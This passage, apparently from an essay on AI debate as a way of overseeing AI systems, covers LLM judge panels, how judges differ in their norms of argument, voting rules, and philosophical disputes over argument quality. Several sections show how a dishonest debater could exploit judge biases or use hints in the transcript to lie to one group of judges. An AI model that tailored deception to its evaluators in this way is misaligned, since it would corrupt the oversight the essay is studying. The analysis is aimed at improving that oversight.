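Weighting by confidence makes sense if confident judges are right more often, as they were in this experiment, where those who reported at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. On a panel with mixed norms, though, this weighting would give less influence to judges who tend towards moderate ratings, even if they were right just as often. Developers could correct for this by comparing each judge's confidence with their record, but only on questions with known answers.

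### Panels of language models

Carro and colleagues controlled how many language-model judges on each panel began on each side by putting the right or wrong general belief into each judge's instructions. They then compared ways of reaching a verdict.

Forcing a panel to agree made it less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during deliberation. Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three judges had started with the right belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

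Pressure to conform explains much of this. When the panel had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Without that requirement, the figures were 25% and 8%. In panels of three copies that were free to disagree, minority judges were more likely to give up a correct belief (25.8% of cases) than to correct a wrong one (17.7%).

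Deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges came from several models and had different demographic profiles, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% when they were copies of the same model. The mixed panels changed both the models and the profiles, so it's unclear which made the difference. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably help under any of the procedures tested.

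The same paper summarises theoretical work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata on judge hacking in debates that break a question into smaller ones. They show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue that a diverse jury may reduce the danger, but that a larger jury doesn't help if its members share a bias. They consider a jury's performance on the worst claims a debater can steer it towards to be the measure that matters. Carro and colleagues measured average performance on assigned statements, which they acknowledge is a different and easier test.

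### Differences of belief and differences of norm

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who already disagreed about COVID-19, choosing 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. Two copies of GPT-4o debated whether a claim was true, for instance that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The judges could question the debaters over three rounds. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles.

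Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate. Both groups improved by about seven points, mainstream judges from 64.2% to 71.1% and sceptics from 62.0% to 69.0%. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges than for sceptics (15.2 points against 4.7). This is because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. When a consultant argued against the right answer, 39.5% of mainstream judges ended with that answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

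This is encouraging evidence that debate can help people who start from opposite beliefs, but it doesn't show that debate helps people with different norms of argument. Two judges may disagree about masks but both accept that a well-run trial would settle it, so a debater who produces the trial gives them a reason to converge. Two other judges may have no opinion about masks but still draw opposite conclusions from the same debate, because one trusts the trial and the other trusts a doctor with thirty years' experience. More evidence of either kind could push them further apart.

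Real judges can differ in both their initial opinions and their norms. Someone who is sceptical about COVID-19 may also distrust health agencies as sources, which is partly a norm about evidence. An experimenter could separate the two by comparing judges from different groups who gave the same probability before the debate. If their verdicts on the same transcript still differed consistently, their initial opinion of the claim couldn't explain the difference. Neither experiment selected judges by their norms, and the demographic profiles that Carro and colleagues gave their language models vary those norms indirectly at best.

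### A panel of five

Judges' norms could affect the result of a vote. Suppose a question has a right answer, and judges who hold norm A pick it 80% of the time. Judges who hold norm B pick it only 40% of the time, perhaps because the best evidence is a statistic and they give more weight to personal experience. Assume for now that the judges' mistakes are independent.

Five judges with norm A reach a correct majority when three, four or all five of them are right. The probabilities are 20.5%, 41.0% and 32.8%, which add up to 94%. For five judges with norm B, the total is 32%. Majority voting therefore makes a panel more accurate than a single judge under norm A, but less accurate under norm B.

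On a panel of three A judges and two B judges, there are three ways to get a correct majority:

- All three A judges are right (51.2%), and the others don't matter.
- Two A judges are right (38.4%) and at least one B judge is (64%), which contributes 24.6%.
- One A judge is right (9.6%) and both B judges are (16%), which contributes 1.5%.

The total is 77%, which is worse than one A judge alone. On this question, a developer would do best to leave out the B judges.

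But that requires knowing which norm suits the question. Suppose the positions are reversed on half of all questions, for instance because the statistics are misleading and people with direct experience know better.

| Panel | Questions that suit norm A | Questions that suit norm B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five A judges | 94% | 32% | 63% |
| Three A judges and two B judges | 77% | 62% | 70% |

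The mixed panel is better on average and much better in its worse case. The worse case matters most in AI debate because a dishonest debater will steer towards the questions that a panel handles badly. Steering could give that debater a 68% chance of winning against five A judges, compared with 38% against the mixed panel.

A simple majority still lets a debater ignore the smaller group, because three votes from the A judges are enough to win. A developer could also require at least one vote from each group. Debaters would then have to offer reasons that both norms recognise, but more debates would end without a winner. The calculation also assumes that the question has a right answer.

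### Errors that judges share

The calculation also assumed that judges make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that each of five judges is right 80% of the time, but half of each judge's mistakes have a cause that misleads the whole panel, such as an irrelevant statistic presented fluently. Then all five judges are wrong in 10% of debates. In the rest, each judge is right about 89% of the time, and the majority is nearly always right. The panel's accuracy falls from 94% to 89%, and adding more judges can't raise it above 90%.

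LLM judges tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined 20 combinations of model, task and format, and in 14 of them at least 70% of the judges' errors were of this kind. This shared tendency makes it more likely that judges are wrong about the same solutions, but doesn't prove it. Developers could check by having several models judge the same debates and comparing which ones each model gets wrong.

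An old legal rule addresses the danger of shared error. The Talmud, the central compilation of rabbinic law and discussion, describes the Sanhedrin, a court that tried the gravest cases before 23 or 71 judges. If all the judges voted to convict, the court had to acquit. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, interprets this as protection against a ruler who has bribed or threatened the court. Such a ruler can easily force a unanimous verdict, so unanimity suggests that the judges weren't free. A single dissent makes the other votes more credible because it suggests that the judges voted freely.

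The same reasoning applies to a panel of five AI judges who are each right 80% of the time. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that something makes all five vote for Alice whether or not she is right. Dewan's model compares how likely a vote is if Alice is right with how likely it is if she is wrong. For a four-to-one vote, the ratio is (0.8/0.2)³, or 64 to 1. For a unanimous vote, it is

(0.9 × 0.8⁵ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1),

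which is only about 4 to 1. The fifth vote weakens the case for Alice, because it brings back the possibility that nobody was judging independently.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that a common cause always affects every judge. A trick that fooled four out of five would produce the kind of vote that is most reliable according to the model. Judges also all agree when a question is easy, so developers would be unwise to reverse unanimous verdicts. But they could check a sample of these verdicts by another method instead of treating them as the safest.

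Other parts of the procedure are easier to borrow. The most junior judges voted first, before they could defer to their seniors. Carro and colleagues found that minority judges often yielded to the majority in discussion, so LLM judges could likewise vote before they see each other's answers. The court also needed a majority of one to acquit but two to convict, so the voting rule itself imposed a burden of proof. A panel deciding whether a new AI system is safe could require a larger majority for "safe" than for "unsafe".

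Dewan's explanation is a modern reconstruction. The medieval jurist Maimonides applied the rule to a court whose judges all favour conviction from the outset. He explained that such a court is flawed because a capital court must include someone who would argue for the accused. Disagreement resolution would meet this requirement, because its consultants start with different answers. Dewan's reasoning supports it less, since two consultants with similar training could end up agreeing for reasons unrelated to the truth.

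## The same debate judged under different rules

Judges can agree about every fact in a transcript and still disagree about who won. An invented debate makes it easier to trace each verdict to the rule behind it. Alice and Bob debate whether the surface of Venus is hotter on average than the surface of Mercury. Alice argues, not very skilfully, that it is, and Bob argues that it isn't. Alice is right, because Venus stays at about 465 °C day and night, whereas Mercury reaches about 430 °C at its hottest and falls to about −180 °C at night.

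1. Alice says that Venus is hotter because it has the thicker atmosphere, and a world with a thicker atmosphere is always hotter. A car with closed windows heats up in the same way.
2. Bob says that Venus isn't hotter. Mercury is nearer the sun, and each square metre of it gets about three and a half times as much sunlight. Alice never answers this point.
3. Alice appeals to authority. A professor of planetary science says that Venus is the hottest planet.
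4. Bob points out that Titan, Saturn's largest moon, has a thicker atmosphere than the Earth, so by Alice's rule it should be hotter than the Earth. He attacks her rule without putting another in its place.
5. Alice agrees that Titan is far colder, which contradicts what she said in turn 1. She now says that a thicker atmosphere makes a world hotter only if the two are about equally far from the sun.
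6. Bob objects that she has changed her reason. Venus and Mercury aren't equally far from the sun, so he asks her to prove that the atmosphere of Venus makes up for the greater distance.
7. Alice replies that Soviet landers measured more than 450 °C on the surface of Venus, and that Mercury never gets hotter than about 430 °C.
8. Bob offers a compromise. Mercury has more sunlight and Venus has more air, so they could agree that the two planets are about equally hot.

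| Rules | Winner | Deciding turn | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive debating, with no new arguments in the second half | Bob | 2 | Alice leaves the sunlight argument unanswered, and her measurements come too late to count |
| Nyāya jalpa | Bob | 5 | Alice changes her reason, and Bob points it out |
| Tibetan debate | Bob | 5 | Alice contradicts her own earlier claim |
| Islamic disputation | Alice | 7 | Alice proves her thesis another way, and Bob has no objection left |
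| Mohist standard | Alice | None | Venus is hotter |

In competitive debate, an unanswered argument counts as conceded, so Alice has in effect accepted that stronger sunlight makes Mercury the hotter planet. Jacobs's *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model* lists rejoinder among six obligations that debate theory places on a reasonable arguer, and Alice has not met it. Her measurements would answer Bob, but American policy debate doesn't allow new arguments in the second half. In a format that does, Alice would probably win, because Bob doesn't answer the measurements either, and they are about temperature itself.

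Under Nyāya rules, Titan makes Alice's reason inconclusive. A false reason is itself a condition of defeat, the last of the 22 that Shah explains. Alice also meets the condition of shifting the reason when she adds a qualification to rescue hers. But Bob has to point out her faults. Prets notes that in the Nyāyasūtra's six-step debate about sound, the objector missed a chance to win by not naming the defender's fault. If Bob had left out his first remark in turn 6, he would have been at fault too.

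Under Tibetan rules Alice is the defender, and she formally loses because her two statements about thick atmospheres can't both be true. However, she has given up only her general rule, not her claim about Venus. To refute that claim too, a challenger would have to keep arguing, and he would fail once she mentioned the measurements.

The rules of Islamic disputation are more lenient about a bad first argument. When Bob shows that Alice's proof would make Titan hotter than the Earth, she may drop it and prove her thesis another way. She can also use her measurements to answer the sunlight argument, because a debater may answer a counter-proof with a proof of the opposite conclusion. But this leniency helps only a debater who has another proof. In 1950, when nobody had measured the surface temperature of Venus, Bob would have silenced Alice even though her thesis was true.

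By the Mohist standard, Alice wins because her claim fits Venus, regardless of what either debater says in the eight turns. She would have won in 1950 as well. This standard always favours the honest debater, but a judge can't apply it without already knowing the answer. In AI debate experiments, the researchers apply it when they compare verdicts with an answer key.

The appeal to authority and the offer of compromise don't decide the debate under any of these rules, but they could still sway a judge who isn't following set rules. A judge who trusts experts as much as statistics might have made up their mind at the appeal to authority in turn 3. The compromise in turn 8 is more dangerous because it sounds like a concession. If the planets are equally hot, then Venus isn't hotter, so a judge who accepts the compromise has accepted Bob's answer.

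All five sets of rules would have favoured Alice if she had opened with the measurements, answered the sunlight argument and made no claim about atmospheres in general. She would then have dropped no point, changed no reason and contradicted nothing. A fully trained debater should argue this way, so on questions like this one, better training might remove many of the differences between the verdicts under different rules. Training would help less on a question such as whether a new AI system is scheming, because nobody has a measurement to open with.

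The invented debate contains these faults because the rulebooks treat them differently. It illustrates how verdicts can differ but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

Two ancient manuals disagree in this way about debates with nearly the same structure. In the Nyāyasūtra's debate about sound, neither side establishes anything. Prets compares it with a debate in the Upāyahṛdaya, the early Buddhist manual. There the defender argues that the self is eternal because, unlike a pot, it was not produced by anything, and the objector replies that this leaves the matter in doubt. The defender answers that anyone could raise such a doubt about any metaphysical proof. In both debates the defender makes a general complaint where a decisive reason is needed. But the Buddhist manual accepts the original objection as a valid refutation, so the objector wins outright. That result also suited a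 Buddhist author, since Buddhists deny an eternal self.

### Training on two groups of judges

Suppose that an honest debater wins 80% of the time with one group of judges and 40% with another, perhaps because the second group penalizes a debater for any change in their reasons. If three quarters of the judges belong to the first group, the honest debater wins 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% of debates. A developer who sees only that figure will conclude that honesty is the winning strategy, even though the dishonest debater wins 60% of the time with the second group.

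| What the debater does | Wins with the first group | Wins with the second group | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always argues for the truth | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Always lies | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Tells the first group the truth and lies to the second | 80% | 60% | 75% |

A debater does best by always arguing for the truth if it can't tell the groups apart. If it can, it gains five points by lying to the second group, and training pushes it towards doing so.

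In practice a debater might have only a hint about who is judging. Let p be the probability, given the hint, that the judge belongs to the second group. An honest debater then wins with probability

0.8(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.8 − 0.4p,

which falls below one half only when p is above 0.75. Before any hint, p is 0.25, so the odds are three to one against the second group. To turn them into three to one in favour, the hint has to be nine times as common with judges from the second group as with judges from the first. A guess that is right 90% of the time for both groups only breaks even.

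Some hints could be stronger. If the groups speak different languages, the language of the debate reveals which group the judge belongs to. A judge who asks questions or comments during the debate, as in the New York experiment, may reveal what they count as a good reason. Prasad and Nguyen gave their debaters the judging criteria in advance. If different judges used different criteria, this would remove any need to guess. The debater doesn't need to understand culture to use such hints, as long as something it can see in the transcript correlates with a different pattern of rewards.

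Human debaters look for such hints deliberately. Hanson describes academic debaters who choose their arguments and delivery to fit what they think the judge believes. A debating textbook, *The Code of the Debater*, has a chapter on adapting to judges that includes advice on collecting information about them. The physicians of the Caraka-saṃhitā likewise assessed the assembly before they spoke.

Hiding the judge's identity takes away the incentive to lie, but it doesn't correct the verdicts. Judges in the second group would still pick the wrong answer 60% of the time. If developers trained the system only on those verdicts, lying would become the better strategy even for a debater that knew nothing about the judges. The problem gets worse if debaters may choose their own answers, as in the 2018 proposal. Both debaters would prefer the false answer in front of the second group, and those judges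 might never hear the true one.

Developers could find the two groups without asking judges about their backgrounds if they had some questions with known answers and each judge saw many debates. Over 20 debates, a typical judge from the first group would get about 16 right, and one from the second about eight. Developers who looked only at the overall accuracy of 70% couldn't tell this situation from one in which every judge is right 70% of the time.

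### Whether a good argument is good everywhere

Bob wins under three of the five sets of rules, including the Tibetan rules, but that doesn't make Mercury hotter than Venus. The historical rulebooks are good evidence that norms of argument differ, but not that the truth differs with them. Nyāya writers explicitly said that a debater could lose while defending a true doctrine.

Philosophers disagree about a claim between these two, that the same argument can be good in one culture and bad in another. Siegel (1999) rejects it in *Argument Quality and Cultural Difference*. He holds that an argument is good if its premises support its conclusion, regardless of who assesses it. On his view, the relevant assessor is a hypothetical fair-minded one, not any actual person with a particular upbringing.

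Siegel agrees with his opponents that everyone judges from some cultural position, but thinks they draw the wrong conclusion from it. People often step outside their current point of view, even though nobody can step outside every point of view at once. A small child who knows only whole numbers says that there is no number between 1 and 2, and a few years later can explain why that was wrong. Logicians at Harvard in the 1870s accepted arguments that philosophers there now reject as the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a run of one result makes the other more likely. In both cases people gave up a standard for one they could show to be better.

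He also argues that although people always state principles in a particular place, time and language, those principles can still apply elsewhere. If they couldn't, nobody could claim that a reason accepted only in their own circle ought to convince anyone outside it.

Siegel considers his main argument to be that the opposing view undermines itself. Someone who argues that the quality of arguments depends on culture offers reasons for that view and expects people from other cultures to find them good. That expectation relies on what Siegel calls "transcultural normative reach". A critic could avoid this problem by not arguing for the view, but would then give nobody a reason to accept it.

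This works well against anyone who says that no reason is ever good outside its own culture. It works less well against the narrower claim that two particular groups share no standard that would settle their current dispute. It also doesn't identify the right standard. Two judges could agree that some standards hold everywhere, yet each could believe that those standards are their own.

Rhetoricians have raised a different objection. Tindale argues that Western theorists define reasons too narrowly, and that dreams, rituals, landscapes and stories also serve as evidence in some societies. Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, answers that taking something to be a good reason doesn't make it one. A gambler may take ten reds in a row as a reason to bet on black, and may persuade others, but the wheel is no more likely to stop on black. Stories and myths can persuade, and Siegel thinks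 this is worth studying, but he denies that they therefore justify a belief.

He also accepts that people can legitimately assess an argument in several ways, including by how well it persuades and how well the arguers behave. So the first three verdicts in the table don't contradict his position. They mostly concern how Alice argued, and a fair-minded reader could agree that she argued badly and that her measurements were still an excellent reason.

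In *That Obscure Object of (Philosophical) Desire*, Olmos (2023) gives one of the strongest replies to Siegel, who treats an argument as a fixed set of premises with a conclusion, which anyone can lift out and assess. Olmos thinks real disputes rarely contain such arguments. People offer considerations, qualify them, answer each other and change the question as they go, and a philosopher who extracts a neat argument is like someone drawing constellations among the stars. She adds that Western people, including scientists, also use stories and dreams as good reasons but forget about them when they write theories of argument.

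Her deeper objection concerns where standards come from. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justification, call some reasons objective. According to Olmos, these are the reasons that participants in the current discussion treat as objective, because no one can check from outside it. People do contrast the accepted standard with the correct one, but she sees this as a move within an argument, usually made by someone who hopes their own proposal will become the accepted standard. Someone else may later overturn that standard in the same way.

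Siegel (2024), in *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, grants that all assessment happens within human practices, but insists that those practices contain what people need to criticise and improve them. He returns to the gambler's fallacy as an example of such an improvement. Both papers argue that standards change through argument and that any current standard might be wrong, but they disagree about whether the new standard was already correct before anyone adopted it.

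The case of the gambler's fallacy favours Siegel, because roulette wheels behaved the same way before and after logicians changed their minds. But anyone can check a roulette wheel by counting the results. Where no such check exists, it is harder to tell an improvement from a change of fashion. A developer also gets verdicts from actual judges rather than a hypothetical fair-minded one. Even if Siegel is entirely right, his argument shows that verdicts can be mistaken but doesn't identify which ones are.

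Cultural differences may also prevent a debate from starting. *From Arguing Within to Arguing Across Boundaries* (1998) argues that independent traditions have neither neutral ground nor a shared vocabulary for discussing their differences. If each side insists on its own first premises, the two can't even agree on what they are disputing. In some settings, asking whether American astronauts landed on the moon would bring scorn instead of an argument. Siegel could reply that people learn each other's vocabularies all the time, as the child learns fractions. But that takes years, and an AI debate may last three rounds.

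According to Amossy (2009), in *Commentary on Manfred Kraus's "Culture Sensitive Arguments"*, Kraus tries to identify which types of argument are sensitive to culture. This seems a more practical question for developers than whether all standards are relative. In the debate about Venus, the weight given to a professor's opinion probably varies more from place to place than the weight given to a thermometer reading.

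Ignoring other cultures doesn't necessarily make an argument worse. Siegel (2006), replying to Bailin, points out that relying on unchecked sources makes a belief less worthy, but failing to consider other cultures' beliefs may not.

### Moulton's objection to the adversary method

Siegel and his critics disagree about how to assess arguments once people have made them. Moulton (2003), in *A Paradigm of Philosophy*, objects to the assumption that a contest is the best way to do this. She describes how philosophers came to treat debate between opponents as the only serious test of an idea. Much like the designers of AI debate, they reason that a thesis is more likely to be correct if it has survived the strongest opposition. Moulton doubts that hostility brings out people's best reasoning, but otherwise has little objection to debate as one method among several. She objects mainly to treating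 it as the standard for all the others.

She argues that before a debate can begin, the parties must share some premises and agree on what counts as a good argument, which data are relevant and how to decide the winner. So debaters who differ over norms of argument can't settle that difference by debating it, because they would first have to choose the norms for that debate. Alice and Bob never discuss whether a late measurement should count, yet in a tournament the answer determines who wins.

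Moulton also thinks the arguments that work best against an opponent are often poor guides to what to believe. She mainly criticizes the use of counterexamples, and illustrates the problem with Judith Jarvis Thomson's well-known paper on abortion. Thomson grants her opponents that a fetus is a person, then imagines someone who wakes up connected to a violinist who will die if unplugged within nine months. If it is permissible to disconnect the violinist, being a person isn't enough to give the fetus a right to stay connected. Moulton admires the argument but points out that it defeats only one line of reasoning and leaves out most of what someone deciding about an abortion has to consider, such as their responsibilities to other people.

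Titan, the moon Bob cites, is a counterexample of this kind. It refutes Alice's claim that thicker atmospheres always make worlds hotter, but gives no reason to think that Mercury is hotter than Venus. A judge who overlooks this will reward Bob for a point that doesn't support his answer.

Moulton adds that losing a public debate is rarely a good reason to give up a belief, because the loser can usually blame their performance rather than the thesis. Alice would be right to blame hers. Moulton's remark is about the debaters, but it also applies to anyone who treats the verdict as evidence. A verdict is better evidence about the answer when it depends less on how skilfully each side argued.

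Her other main criticism is that a debate takes claims one at a time, when most belong to a larger system of ideas. Someone who loses one argument can keep the system and support it with a different argument. AI debate deliberately narrows a dispute to a single point, which leaves it open to this criticism, especially on questions where many pieces of evidence have to fit together.

Some writers defend adversarial argument. IAI's *Should We Do Philosophy In Dialogue or Debate?* argues that being challenged is important for finding the truth, and describes question sessions in which the audience alleges fallacies and proposes counterexamples. The blog post *Adversarialism in Philosophy* criticises the rudeness of academic philosophers but defends their adversarial culture. It describes philosophy as a discipline that creates problems instead of solving them, and traces this to Socrates, who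 went around Athens unsettling people's everyday beliefs. This defence would not work for developers who want a debate to produce an answer.

In Moulton's view, Socrates looked for premises that the other person already accepted and used them to help that person see a mistake, not to beat them. His method therefore depended on convincing that person and not an audience. Tibetan challengers also work from the defender's own answers, but they do try to win.

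Moulton suggests asking which plausible premises would make an argument a good one, instead of scoring points. A judge who did this with turn 1 would drop the word "always" and consider whether the atmosphere of Venus traps enough heat to outweigh the greater distance from the sun. It does, and that is the correct explanation. But the judge would have to be equally generous to Bob, and a dishonest debater could leave gaps for the judge to fill.
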